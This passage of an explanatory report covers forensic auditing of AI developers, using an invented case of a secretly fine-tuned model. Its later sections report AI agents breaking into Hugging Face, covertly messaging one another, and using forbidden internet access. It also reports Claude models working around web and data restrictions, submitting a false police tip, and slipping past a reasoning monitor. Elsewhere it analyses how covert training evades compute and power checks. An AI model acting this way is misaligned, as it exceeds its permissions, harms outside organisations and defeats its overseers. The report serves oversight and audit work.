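- **Chip telemetry.** AI chips report their power draw, temperature and memory use, and monitoring software collects the readings. If the scheduler lists a chip as idle for five days but it drew nearly full power throughout, someone needs to explain why. The readings may not last, though. Prometheus, a popular monitoring program, keeps them for 15 days unless told otherwise.
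- **Network traffic.** Chips that train one model together have to combine their results after every step, which causes regular bursts of traffic between the same machines. Network equipment usually logs the volume of traffic and not its content, so an auditor could see that the machines worked together but not on what.
- **Storage writes.** If the flagship has 400 billion weights and each takes two bytes, a checkpoint takes up at least 800 gigabytes. A series of writes that size is conspicuous, but a small LoRA adapter would be easy to miss.
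- **Internal billing.** Large companies often charge chip time to each team's budget. The finance department may keep those charges for years after engineers have deleted the logs behind them.

### What genuine training records look like

Auditors need to know what an ordinary run looks like before they can recognise an odd one. Two published accounts from Meta are old but still useful. In 2022 Meta released the logbook of the engineers who trained the language model OPT-175B on 992 chips. Hardware failures forced at least 35 manual restarts in about two months, and when training became unstable the engineers went back to an earlier checkpoint and changed the settings. Meta's 2024 paper on Llama 3 reports 466 interruptions in 54 days of training the largest model on about 16,000 chips, of which 419 were unplanned, roughly one every three hours.

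The pace also varies between interruptions. Every training step waits for the slowest chip, so one weak component can slow a whole job. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) collects measurements showing that overheated chips and congested network links can cut a run's speed by tens of percent, for periods ranging from tens of seconds to hours. Temperature changes over the day shift the speed by another 1–2%.

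The log of a large run should therefore show crashes, repeated steps and slow patches, many of which should match the repair team's tickets. This check is less useful for a small job. At Llama 3's failure rate, a job using 70,000 accelerator-hours would have only one or two unplanned interruptions, so a log with none would not be unusual.

### Compute accounting

Compute accounting starts with all the chip time the company had:

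accelerator-hours available = declared jobs + idle time + faults + unexplained remainder

The auditors multiply the number of chips by the hours in the period, then subtract the chip-hours spent on jobs the company has declared and can explain, on idle time, and on faults. They estimate idle time from telemetry, and faults from repair tickets and the gaps between crashes and restarts. An undeclared run has to fit into the remaining chip-hours, unless somebody has exaggerated one of the subtracted amounts.

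Suppose the company has 50,000 chips and the auditors examine 90 days. The total is

50,000 × 90 × 24 = 108 million accelerator-hours.

An H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, can do at most about 989 trillion operations a second in a common number format. Real programs don't reach that, because chips spend time waiting for data and for one another. At 40% of the maximum, one chip performs

989 × 10^12 × 0.4 × 3,600 ≈ 1.42 × 10^18 operations an hour.

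A run of 10^25 operations, the level above which the EU's AI Act presumes a model poses systemic risk, then needs about 7 million chip-hours. The executives' fine-tuning job is much smaller. If it took 10^23 operations, it needed about 70,000 chip-hours, which is equivalent to leaving 33 of the 50,000 chips out of the count for the whole period.

| Size of run (operations) | Accelerator-hours needed | Share of the total | Would it fit in a 1% unexplained remainder? |
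|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | 70 million | 65% | No |
| 10^25 | 7 million | 6.5% | No |
| 10^24 | 700,000 | 0.65% | Yes |
| 10^23 | 70,000 | 0.065% | Yes, fifteen times over |

If the auditors can explain 99% of the hours, they can rule out an unlisted run of more than about 1.5 × 10^24 operations on these machines. The limit depends on how efficiently the secret run used its chips. At 60% of the chips' maximum speed instead of 40%, the 10^25-operation run would need 4.7 million hours, still far more than 1% of the total.

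To rule out the executives' job this way, the auditors would have to account for all but 0.065% of the hours. I doubt any large cluster keeps records that complete, and Llama 3 suggests why.

Meta reported that more than 90% of the 54 days went to effective training, so the lost time may have been as much as 2 million accelerator-hours. An error of a few percent in that figure would be enough to hide the secret job.

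### Checking the hours that declared jobs took

The equation also assumes that declared jobs needed all the hours charged to them. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, consider how one country could check another's use of AI chips. For clusters that both sides know about, they describe three ways to test whether declared work accounts for the computing:

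- Work out how many hours the declared jobs should have taken if they ran efficiently.
- Estimate the total number of operations from physical measurements such as power draw, and compare it with the operations declared.
- Check that the chips' power draw or other physical behaviour over time fits the declared jobs.

For the efficiency test, the hours accounted for are

declared operations ÷ (maximum operations per hour × utilisation),

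where utilisation is the share of the maximum speed that a good engineer could achieve. Suppose the company declares a run of 10^25 operations and the scheduler shows that it took 8 million hours. That implies a utilisation of 35%. An auditor who thinks 40% was achievable would accept 7 million hours and ask about the other million, which is enough for fourteen jobs like the executives'. But 35% is a perfectly ordinary figure. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that an honest developer could fail this test, and suggest that auditors use a realistic estimate of what is achievable or help the developer run its jobs more efficiently.

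Power measurements are less precise than one might expect. The energy that an operation takes depends on the number format, the values the chip multiplies and its voltage, all of which the operator controls. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculate how much hidden work a perfect power meter would fail to exclude, as a share of what the machines could do at full speed. If the hidden work has enough machine time, the limit is

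[*h*(*a* − *b*) + *s*] ÷ *c*.

Here *h* is the share of capacity that declared work used, *a* and *b* are the most and least energy a declared operation could take, *s* is the uncertainty about cooling and other overheads per unit of capacity, and *c* is the least energy a hidden operation could take.

Measurements from A100 chips, an older Nvidia model, gave a worst-case limit of 1.16. The limit can exceed 1 because hidden work may use a simpler number format that runs twice as fast. It fell to 0.059 when the verifier could also rerun the declared work under the same conditions and other restrictions applied. For the 50,000 chips in the example, that still allows about 2.3 × 10^25 operations, more than twice the 10^25 run that counting hours would exclude. Newer chips may give different figures, but power readings alone cannot detect a fine-tuning job.

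### Recognising training from a chip's behaviour

Checking the chips' physical behaviour is more promising. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, recorded nine standard readings from Nvidia chips once a second during 1,404 runs of various programs. Their classifier distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy. Accuracy was between 43% and 87% on the hardest disguised jobs, which were of kinds absent from its training data. The classifier also wrongly flagged about 3% of non-training jobs, so an auditor who used it on 10,000 such jobs would have about 300 false alarms to investigate.

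Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a sensor to one chip's power cable and recorded the current during permitted work. A program that had learned only from those recordings then detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among ordinary use, typically within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. One alarm is too few to estimate a rate from, but if it were typical, 50,000 chips would produce more than 5,000 false alarms an hour. The method also depends on the recordings containing only permitted work. When Kimpson added training to them, the program could miss hidden training without any sign of a problem.

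A meter for the whole building would be easier to install. Kimpson and colleagues simulated a data centre in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* and looked for the rhythm of training in its power use, as the chips alternate about once a second between computing and exchanging results. Their method found at least 96% of undisguised runs, with false alarms in 1% of tests. The best disguise they tried escaped detection for a full day in 13% of runs, but in small-scale tests it needed 93% more computing to train an equally good model. Some innocent work, such as large batches of model evaluations, has a similar rhythm.

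In that simulation, though, the target run drew 90% of the AI workload's peak power. Small fine-tuning jobs were treated as normal background, which would have included the executives' job.

All these methods have a simpler problem in the invented case. The auditors arrive in November, too late to install a sensor for April, so they can use only readings that the company kept. The building meter in the simulation had to take at least two readings a second. Electricity records with one reading every 15 minutes might show a big, steady training run, since *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026) describes training as a fairly constant load over hours, while ordinary use fluctuates with demand. These records would not show a job on 1% of the chips.

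Even perfect classification could not tell a secret fine-tuning job from the hundreds of legitimate ones at an AI developer, where people train models every day. It could, however, expose training on machines that are supposed to be serving customers. Baker and colleagues consider broad classification too coarse to verify compliance by itself. In the working draft *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya similarly expects that neither total training computation nor the split between training and use would be enough to catch covert development, and proposes collecting evidence about each workload.

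### Why experiments are the natural hiding place

Most of a developer's research computing does not go into the models it releases. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) attributes only 9.6% of that to the final runs behind released models. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data, models that OpenAI never released, and other research. The OpenAI figures come from press reports about investor documents, which included projections for the end of the year.

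Denain and Wu found the same pattern at two smaller Chinese companies that published financial accounts before going public. Final runs made up 22.6% of research computing costs at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, though both estimates are rough.

At $2 an hour, a typical rental price for an H100, the executives' job would cost about $140,000. That is 0.003% of the roughly $4.5 billion OpenAI spent on everything except final runs. Budgets have grown since then, which makes a job of a given size easier to overlook every year. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on computing for all purposes in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget.

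Experiments are also messy. Denain and Wu mention failed jobs, debugging and waits between runs, all of which leave chips idle. Researchers give jobs careless names, abandon them halfway and fine-tune copies of the flagship model for many reasons, so a secret fine-tuning run would hardly stand out.

Compute accounting can't detect a secret training run that someone submits through the ordinary scheduler and labels as an experiment. The run counts as a declared job, so no hours are left unaccounted for. Auditors therefore have to check what the jobs were for as well as add up their hours.

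The employee's allegation makes the search manageable. Suppose the scheduler lists 600,000 jobs between March and June. The auditors could use storage logs to find the 9,000 that opened a flagship checkpoint, then narrow those to the 140 that used more than 20,000 accelerator-hours and saved new weights. They could ask each job's owner for the results, since a genuine experiment normally leaves a chart, a message or at least someone who remembers it. They should also add up the hours for each account, in case someone split a large job into many small ones.

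### Reinforcement learning looks like ordinary use

During reinforcement learning, generating the model's attempts uses chips in nearly the same way as generating responses for customers. Only the later stage, when the weights are adjusted, resembles other kinds of training. Rahman and Tajdari's list of training jobs has no category for reinforcement learning, so their accuracy figures may not apply to it.

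Denain and Wu call this kind of training "inference-heavy" (inference means running a model to get answers) and assume that it uses chips inefficiently, with a utilisation of 5–20% in their main text and 1–10% in their appendix. At 10%, a job of 10^23 operations would need about 280,000 accelerator-hours instead of 70,000. The job would therefore make up a larger share of the total hours, but if 1% of those hours were unaccounted for, three such jobs could still be hidden among them.

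Auditors can look for frequent updates to a model's weights. A server that answers customers may use the same weights for weeks, but a reinforcement learning job has to keep sending updated ones to the machines that generate answers. Repeated transfers of model-sized files to the same machines would be good evidence of training. The source of the requests to the model also helps, because in training they come from a program working through a list of tasks. A team generating synthetic data would send similar requests, but it would have no reason to keep replacing the weights.

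### Machines missing from the list

Everything so far assumes that the company could use no chips beyond the 50,000. Baker and colleagues treat undeclared clusters as a separate problem from undeclared work on known ones, because even perfect records of the known machines contain no information about any others.

Developers often use other companies' computers. OpenAI owned very little of its computing capacity in 2024, according to Epoch AI, and SpaceX now rents computing capacity to Anthropic and Google. Each supplier has its own scheduler or billing system, and computers rented under a small contract might never appear in the developer's main inventory.

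Baker and colleagues suggest looking for hidden clusters by checking suppliers' documents, auditing finances, examining satellite images and tracking chips from the factory onwards. They are concerned with projects that use thousands of chips for months. Satellite images would not help find a $140,000 rental, but an invoice or the cloud provider's records might. The flagship's weights would also have had to leave the company's network, and the network logs might show a transfer of 800 gigabytes to an unfamiliar address.

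Suppose the auditors think that a secret run, if it happened, had an 80% chance of being on the known machines, where their search would have a 90% chance of finding it. If they cannot search anywhere else, their overall chance of finding it is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. A search that found nothing would then lower the probability that the run happened from the earlier 0.3 to about 0.11. But the 80% is a guess about people who may have known which machines an auditor would check. Baker and colleagues point out that a rational cheat would choose the route least likely to be detected, so the auditors should probably use a figure lower than 80%.

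### The job in April

In the invented case, the company keeps Slurm's job records for 12 months but deletes the scripts after eight weeks. One of the 140 jobs, "eval-sweep-3", started on 11 April and ran on 512 chips for 137 hours, or about 70,000 accelerator-hours. The company charged it to the evaluation team, whose manager has never heard of it.

The storage logs show that in the first hour the job's machines opened a flagship checkpoint and all 61 files in the undeclared folder. Over the next five days the machines saved six files, each the size of a full checkpoint, to the results folder named in the deleted configuration file. An evaluation doesn't need to produce new weights, so these records are strong evidence that someone fine-tuned the flagship on the undeclared data, including the employees' private messages.

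Identifying who ran the job is harder because it ran under a shared account that eleven people could use, none of them an executive. On 1 May, someone using the same account moved the last of the six checkpoints to a server for running models. The next day, an administrator created the routing rule for the five accounts.

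## What do access logs show about internal-only use of a model?

The routing rule of 2 May let five accounts reach the private model, but they may not have used it. Auditors can check the access logs for use.

A company can be open about an internal-only model. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic's August 2026 risk report describes a model that is somewhat more capable than Claude Mythos 5 and that the company does not plan to release. The important question in the invented case is whether a few people used a model that the company's staff and board did not know about.

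Examining access logs requires fewer rare specialists than searching for the training run. Gomez and colleagues class audits of logging, usage monitoring and access to unreleased models as "system-level", and judge that ordinary IT and security audit skills transfer well to them.

### The layers of record

A request to an internal model passes through several systems, and each may keep its own log.

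| Layer | What an entry usually contains | What it helps to establish | Common gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity and permissions | Account, permission granted or removed, who granted it | Who could use the model | Several people share one account |
| Stored weights | Account, file, time, amount read | Who loaded or copied the model | Nobody switched on logging of reads |
| Model gateway | Account, model, time, length of request and answer | Who used it, and when | Requests can go straight to the server |
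| Saved conversations | The text of requests and answers | What they used it for | The company deletes the text early |
| Agent actions | Commands run, files opened, websites visited | What the model did on someone's behalf | Many agents share one set of credentials |

Identity systems readily show who has permission today, but auditors need to know who had it on 2 May. They can start from today's list and undo each logged change back to that date. They also have to check groups nested inside other groups, since an executive may have had access only because someone had added the "leadership" group to "serving-admins". Administrators need separate attention because they can often give themselves a permission for an hour and then remove it.

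Reads of stored weights are easier to miss. Amazon's and Google's cloud storage services do not log reads of individual files unless the customer turns that logging on. By default, Google keeps records of reads for 30 days and records of permission changes for 400 days. An auditor who arrives in November may therefore be able to find out who had permission to copy a checkpoint in May, but find no record of who copied it.

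The gateway is a program that receives requests from staff, checks their permissions and passes each request to a server running the right model. Its log is probably the most useful single record of internal use, but the model name in it may not fully identify the model that ran. If the executives had used a small adapter on top of the flagship, the gateway might have logged "flagship" and recorded the adapter's name in another field or not at all.

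Agents make access logs harder to interpret. Charnock and colleagues point out that developers increasingly use their most capable models to automate parts of their own research. One employee can start an agent that starts ten more, and these may make thousands of requests overnight under an account not assigned to any one person. To trace these requests to the employee, auditors need a record of which agent started which.

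### Joining the records

Suppose the gateway logged a request at 9:14 p.m. on 3 June from one account to a model labelled "m-417". The auditors would look up who held the account that day and which laptop they used to sign in. They would find the server's startup log, which records which checkpoint the server loaded, and compare that file's hash with the hashes of the checkpoints from the April job. If the company saved the conversation, they should be able to find it by the gateway's request number. Each step uses a different system, so the auditors need to compare the systems' clocks. If one log uses California time and another uses universal time, a request can seem to come seven hours before its answer.

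After tracing individual requests, the auditors can check the totals. A server that runs a language model normally counts the tokens it generates, whether or not the requests came through the gateway:

tokens generated = tokens in the gateway log + known tests + unexplained remainder

If a server loaded the private model's weights but the gateway logged no requests, the server might have been holding a spare copy in case another server failed, or an engineer might have loaded the model to check that it worked. But if the counter shows 30 million generated tokens, someone was using the model by a route that the gateway did not record. The auditors could then search the network logs for machines that connected to the server directly. A broken gateway logger would produce the same mismatch, though it would probably also have lost requests to other models on the same days.

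### Anthropic's searches of its own records

Developers have recently searched their own records on a very large scale. They were looking for misbehaviour by AI agents, not by executives, but their searches give some idea of what can be found in such logs and how long it takes to find it.

On 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, Anthropic began reviewing records of its own cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that staff reviewed 141,006 test runs and by the next day had found three incidents in which Claude models had gained access to real organisations' systems. The incidents involved six runs, about one in 23,500. The earliest dated from April, so the evidence had been in Anthropic's records, unnoticed, for about three months. The two affected organisations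 that Anthropic had reached by then had not noticed anything either.

In September, Anthropic disclosed that its search had missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Staff discovered these in August while gathering material for METR, and found among them a fourth incident, from January, which had gone undetected for about seven months. Anthropic had made the mistake when choosing which transcripts to search, so reading the original 141,006 more carefully would not have revealed the incident.

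Anthropic then ran a much broader search of roughly 481 million transcripts. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, flagged 9.2 million of them, or about 2%, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity.

It is mildly reassuring that the search found all four incidents again. If it caught only half of such incidents, the chance of catching all four would be about 1 in 16. That calculation assumes that the four are typical and that nobody adjusted the search until it caught them. They may not be typical, since they all came from tests built by the same outside partner. A search for web addresses would also give an auditor almost no information about five executives quietly chatting with a private model.

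Anthropic also tested monitors that read a model's written reasoning after the event, and reports that they would have missed the incident involving Mythos 5. The model had kept writing that its surroundings were simulated, which led the monitor to classify the incident as causing no real harm. Explanations in logs can mislead forensic auditors in the same way, so auditors should look at what an account did before they read the reason someone typed into a form.

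Anthropic could not reconstruct some things at all. In July it wrote that Claude believed the real systems were part of an exercise, but by September it thought this claim too strong because it relied on the model's statements about itself. Staff also searched the training data for the origin of the model's biased reasoning and found no definite cause. Anthropic has since given METR wide access for an initial eight weeks, including to transcripts from outside the incident period and to employees, who may share confidential information.

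### The October report

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) covers less serious events. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on its web access. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged that the real-world impact was minimal.

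Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that on 18 July Claude Haiku 4.5, whose task was to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen webpages, used a police tip form to submit a false tip about an unsolved killing in Philadelphia. Anthropic published its report 83 days after the tip.

Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, points out that the report does not give the number of incidents, the number of transcripts reviewed or the share of runs affected. Without these, a reader cannot tell whether the behaviour was common. Anthropic also does not name most of the organisations involved, which is fair because naming them could expose weaknesses in their systems and they had asked it not to. But outsiders therefore can't compare Anthropic's account with the organisations' own logs. The Philadelphia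 police identified themselves, so at least one event has a second record outside the company.

The review was still going on in October. Anthropic had started with cybersecurity tests, then added runs where Claude was supposed to have internet access, and was adding its own internal use of Claude, which is the closest to what auditors would search in the invented case.

### What OpenAI noticed, and when

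OpenAI's records contained warnings well before anyone understood them. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that agents meant to work separately began leaving one another messages on an internal server on 12 May. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using this improvised message board, as well as forbidden internet access. The leaders who responded to a security incident on 5 July did not know about the message board or realise its importance.

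OpenAI's technical report also describes an alert on 27 June. Responders traced the activity to a cybersecurity test, but on-call staff advised them that they did not need to stop it. The agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, three days before OpenAI detected suspicious activity on its own side. OpenAI connected the two events on 20 July.

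Detection took eight days from the start of the intrusion, compared with months at Anthropic, but 68 days from the first message in May. Someone had looked at relevant evidence at least twice before then, so more logging alone would not have been enough. An auditor should ask for the logs, old alerts, and the notes of whoever closed those alerts.

Many of OpenAI's research jobs shared credentials for the internal server by design, so a log entry with only those credentials could not identify which agent was responsible. When staff rebuilt the server after the July outage, the rebuild also cleared the message board, but they had already preserved the old server's storage. A team in more of a hurry could have skipped that step and destroyed some of the best evidence during an ordinary repair.

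OpenAI later reviewed its models' reasoning, actions and final answers from past training and test runs. It improved its monitoring program using lessons from the incident, so the program was probably better at finding similar events than unfamiliar ones.

### The Post Office Horizon affair

The British Post Office scandal shows how much harm can follow when an organisation denies that a kind of access exists and its logs can't settle the matter. In 1999, Post Office branches began using Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu. When Horizon showed a shortfall, the Post Office usually held the self-employed subpostmaster who ran the branch responsible. Courts convicted more than 900 people in cases involving Horizon data, and the Post Office itself brought most of the prosecutions.

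Some subpostmasters suspected that Fujitsu could change a branch's accounts from its own offices. The Post Office denied this for years. In 2012 it hired Second Sight, a small firm of forensic accountants, to look into complaints about Horizon. Second Sight told a parliamentary committee in February 2015 that the Post Office was refusing it material it needed, including full prosecution files. The Post Office ended its contract the next month.

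The public inquiry chaired by Sir Wyn Williams later examined an email that Paula Vennells, then the Post Office's chief executive, had written shortly before that hearing. Vennells asked colleagues for "the true answer" on remote access, but also wrote, "I need to say no it is not possible". The inquiry heard that the accounting firm Deloitte had warned the Post Office in 2014 that people with privileged database access could, at least in principle, alter branch data.

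By then, subpostmasters were preparing to go to court, and 555 people would later join a case against the Post Office. In the Horizon Issues judgment of December 2019, Mr Justice Fraser found that Fujitsu staff had been able to insert, change or delete data in branch accounts without the subpostmaster's knowledge. In the older version of Horizon, they could insert a transaction that appeared to come from the branch's own counter. Richard Roll, a former Fujitsu engineer, had testified about remote changes. A Fujitsu witness first disputed his account, then accepted much of it.

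The logs of privileged access went back only to 2009, and until 2015 they recorded when privileged users logged on and off but not what they did in between. A search of the 2012 logs would not have found an improper change even if someone had made one, so *d* in the earlier formula would have been close to zero.

An auditor can test what the logs record before searching them. In the invented case, the auditors could ask an administrator to open a harmless file in the checkpoint store, send a request directly to a model server and change a permission, then look for the entries. If one of these actions produces no entry, the lack of such entries elsewhere in the log is little evidence that nobody took that action. The test shows only how logging works in November, so the auditors would also need the history of the logging settings back to April.

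Auditors should also test suppliers' access. Fujitsu, which could alter subpostmasters' accounts, was a supplier to the Post Office. A cloud provider's staff or a contractor might have similar access to the machines that hold an AI developer's model.

### Deleted logs, exemptions and copied weights

Companies delete logs to save money, protect privacy and limit what a thief could steal. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to keep automatic logs for at least six months, but a private chat model would probably not count as high-risk. Even if it did, the company could lawfully have deleted logs from 2 May by mid-November. Auditors need to compare each log's oldest entry with the written retention policy. If the policy requires a year of logs and the log begins in July, they should find out who changed the setting.

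Developers' monitoring of their own use has gaps too. A setting that exempts some traffic from filtering may also stop the company from logging it. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that this happened at Anthropic.

Executives may be exempt from some logging. A company can reasonably keep a chief executive's conversations about a merger or a lawsuit out of logs that junior staff might read, but it can still record that the conversations took place. It could log the account, time, model and length of every request, and encrypt the text so that reading it requires a key held by someone outside management. The company also needs to record changes to the list of exempt accounts, because otherwise someone could hide a month's use by adding a name to the list for that month.

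If someone copies the weights to a separate machine and runs the model there, the company's gateway will not record that use. An 800-gigabyte checkpoint takes a little under two hours to copy at a billion bits a second. At full precision, the model needs more memory than a standard server with eight 80-gigabyte chips has, but rounding each weight from 16 bits to four shrinks the file to about 200 gigabytes, which fits easily. The last useful entries in the company's logs are likely to be the read from storage and the transfer across the network. Purchase records or an asset register may help auditors find the machine, but only a log on the machine itself could show who used it.

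### Privacy for staff and customers

The conversations that would tell auditors the most are also the hardest to justify reading, because employees ask internal models about medical problems, salaries and difficult colleagues. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), the European Court of Human Rights ruled for an employee whose company had read his private messages, partly because it had not told him beforehand about the extent of its monitoring. Auditors working in Europe would need legal advice before opening any conversation, and auditors elsewhere would be wise to get it.

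Auditors can often put off reading the logged text. They could first examine only times, models and amounts of text, with code numbers in place of names. If five accounts used an unlisted model, a lawyer could authorise the auditors to identify those five. The auditors would open the text only if they still needed to know what the model was used for, and only on a machine in a closed room. Gomez and colleagues list such a "clean room", along with tiered access and limits on time and volume, among the ways to manage auditors' access to sensitive information.

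Customers' conversations should rarely be relevant to the invented allegation, but they may be in the same log. Some will not be recorded there. *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* (Kovacs, 2026) describes a business service that combines automated monitoring for misuse with zero data retention. This is good for customers who handle secrets, but it leaves an auditor with less material to check if the company later gives a false account of what a model did.

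A court has already weighed these interests in the newspapers' lawsuit against OpenAI. In May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered the company to keep ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted. OpenAI objected that this broke its promises to users, and the obligation to keep new conversations ended that September. Wang later ordered OpenAI to hand over a sample of 20 million conversations with identifying details removed. A random sample without names works reasonably well for measuring how often a chatbot reproduces newspaper articles, but it would be useless for finding out which executive used a private model.

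Logs also endanger the employee who made the allegation. If they looked up the routing rule in September, the system may have logged the lookup, and an executive could search for everyone who had viewed the rule. The auditors should therefore ask for logs covering many systems and accounts, so that their request does not point to one person, and check whether anyone at the company has already run that search.

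### Who used the executives' model

In the invented case, the auditors begin work on 10 November. The identity records show that four of the five accounts belong to executives and the fifth to a chief of staff.

The shared account that ran the April job is harder to trace to one person, since eleven people could use it. But the company keeps the account's password in a digital vault, which logs whoever retrieves it. Two people retrieved it on 11 April. One of them, the data engineer whose folder contained the employees' messages, retrieved it again on 1 May, shortly before someone moved the checkpoint to the server. The engineer could have given the password to someone else, so the auditors check which laptop signed in, and it was the engineer's both times. They now have good evidence that the engineer ran the job, but they don't have any evidence of who asked for it.

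The gateway keeps its log for 180 days, so the oldest entries are from 14 May and the first twelve days of possible use are missing. Between 14 May and 30 June, when an administrator removed the routing rule, three of the five accounts sent 2,300 requests to the private model. The log contains no requests from the other two. The text of the requests is unavailable because the company does not save executives' conversations.

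The server's counters show 31 million generated tokens for the same weeks. The gateway accounts for 4 million and the engineer's tests for another million, which leaves 26 million unexplained. Network logs show that most of the direct connections came from a machine that runs agents for the executives' office. The agents used a service account, and the company deleted their action logs after 90 days, so the auditors cannot find out who gave the agents their tasks or what those tasks were.

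The employee had also claimed that nobody outside a small group could use the model, but the identity records show that six administrators outside that group could have reached the server directly. The auditors find no connections from those administrators' accounts, though the logs would not identify an administrator who connected through the agents' service account.

A more worrying entry shows that on 27 June, three days before the routing rule disappeared, somebody used the shared account to read the whole checkpoint, and about 800 gigabytes went to a machine in a storeroom. The company says it scrapped the machine in August. Its asset register lists the disposal but gives no serial number.

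## How is the evidence secured so that others can rely on it?

The auditors keep a chain of custody, a documented history of who held each piece of evidence and what they did to it, so that a board, a regulator or a court can be confident that nobody changed the records later. This protects the remaining records, but the auditors can't recover the storeroom machine or the logs that the company deleted before they arrived.

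Three guides set out the usual practice:

- NIST's *Guide to Integrating Forensic Techniques into Incident Response*, also known as SP 800-86, comes from the US standards institute. Examiners should plan what to acquire, acquire it, and verify that the copy matches the original. They should log everyone who holds the evidence and everything they do to it, and work only on copies. If they aren't sure whether to preserve something, they should preserve it.
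- Brezinski and Killalea (2002), in *Guidelines for Evidence Collection and Archiving*, or RFC 3227, tell system administrators to capture the shortest-lived records first, to collect before they analyse, and to leave machines running until they have finished collecting.
- ISO/IEC's *Guidelines for identification, collection, acquisition, and preservation of digital evidence* (2012), or ISO/IEC 27037, has four requirements. An outsider must be able to assess the work, and the examiner must be able to justify it. Repeating the work must give the same result, both with the same tools and with different ones.

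All three predate modern AI clusters. The ISO/IEC standard lists devices such as hard drives, phones, cameras and navigation systems, though the list is explicitly not exhaustive.

### The preservation notice

The process starts with a preservation notice, a written instruction to keep records that may matter. It should go to the company's board or outside lawyers, to the administrators who control each deletion setting, and to suppliers such as cloud providers. Automatic deletion may keep running if the notice only asks people to keep "relevant documents", so the notice should also name the systems that delete records. The auditors can check the next day whether each log's oldest entry is still there.

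In the invented case, the employee complained on 6 October, but the company didn't suspend deletion until the auditors arrived on 10 November. If it had done so on 6 October, the gateway's 180-day log would have gone back to 9 April and included the twelve days that are now missing. June's entries in the agents' action logs would still have been lost, because the last of them had expired on 28 September.

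A notice also warns the people under suspicion. Somebody in this case deleted a branch four days after the complaint, so the auditors should copy the most easily destroyed records in the same hour the notice goes out. Under US federal law, destroying records to obstruct a federal investigation carries up to 20 years in prison, which may deter an administrator whom an executive asks to help destroy them.

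### Which records to capture first

Brezinski and Killalea's example order for collecting evidence starts with a computer's processor and memory, then moves to temporary files, disks, logs kept on other machines, and finally archives. This order suits a break-in on one server. At an AI developer, a log on another machine may expire within a day while a checkpoint stays on disk for years, so the auditors should look up how long the company keeps each record before deciding what to collect first.

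NIST adds two other considerations, the likely value of a record and the effort of getting it. On 10 November, the auditors' list might look like this:

| Record | What would disappear next | Value in this case |
|---|---|---|
| Programs running on model servers | Everything in memory, if a server restarts | Moderate, since the private model may still be loaded somewhere |
| Chip telemetry, kept for 15 days | Readings from 26 October | Low, since the job ran in April |
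| Gateway log, kept for 180 days | Entries from 14 May | High |
| Routing and permission histories | Nothing on a schedule, but an administrator could delete them | High |
| Scheduler records, kept for 12 months | Entries from last November | Low for now, since April's are safe until next April |

The auditors would probably start with the gateway log and the routing history, while a colleague listed the programs running on the servers.

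Some well-meant actions destroy evidence. Shutting down a machine erases its memory, and Brezinski and Killalea warn that even disconnecting one from the network can trigger a program that wipes the evidence. They also advise against trusting the programs already on a suspect system, so the auditors should bring their own tools on read-only media. NIST points out that switching on extra logging can also alter evidence and alert the person under investigation.

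### Copying, hashing and logging

For an ordinary disk, an examiner makes a bit-level copy, which reproduces everything on the disk, including deleted data that has not been overwritten. The examiner hashes the original and the copy, checks that the hashes match, and seals the copy. Analysts work on a second copy because opening a file can change its timestamps.

Company staff may have to type the commands, since they know the systems. But an administrator created the routing rule in this case, and NIST prefers an independent third party when a member of the organisation's own response team may be involved. An auditor should at least watch and record every command.

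A custody record for one item, the storage system's log of file reads for April, might begin like this:

| Time (UTC) | What happened to item E-07 | Who |
|---|---|---|
| 10 Nov, 18:05 | Examiner made two copies; both had the hash 5be2d913…; the server's clock was 4 seconds fast | Examiner; company engineer as witness |
| 10 Nov, 18:40 | Examiner sealed the first copy in bag 2291 and locked it in a safe | Examiner; lawyer as witness |
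| 11 Nov, 09:10 | Lawyer took the bag to the law firm's vault; seal intact | Examiner to lawyer |
| 11 Nov, 10:30 | Analyst checked the second copy's hash and began work on it | Analyst |

The record notes the clock error because the auditors will later compare this log with others. *The Chain of Custody in the Era of Modern Forensics* (D'Anna, Puntarello and colleagues, 2023), a review written mainly for forensic doctors, also recommends trusted timestamps. An outside timestamping service digitally signs a document along with the date and time, and the signature is evidence that the document existed by then. The auditors could have their list of hashes stamped on the first evening so that nobody could plausibly accuse them of writing it later.

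### When the storage is too large to copy

A frontier developer has too much data for auditors to copy in full. Suppose the company stores 500 petabytes, or 500 million gigabytes. Copying it all over a fast network link that carries 12.5 gigabytes a second would take 463 days. The company also can't stop serving customers while auditors copy its disks, and it has good reason to keep its weights on site.

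A workable substitute has three parts: a hashed inventory of everything, full copies of selected records, and sealed originals of the most important items.

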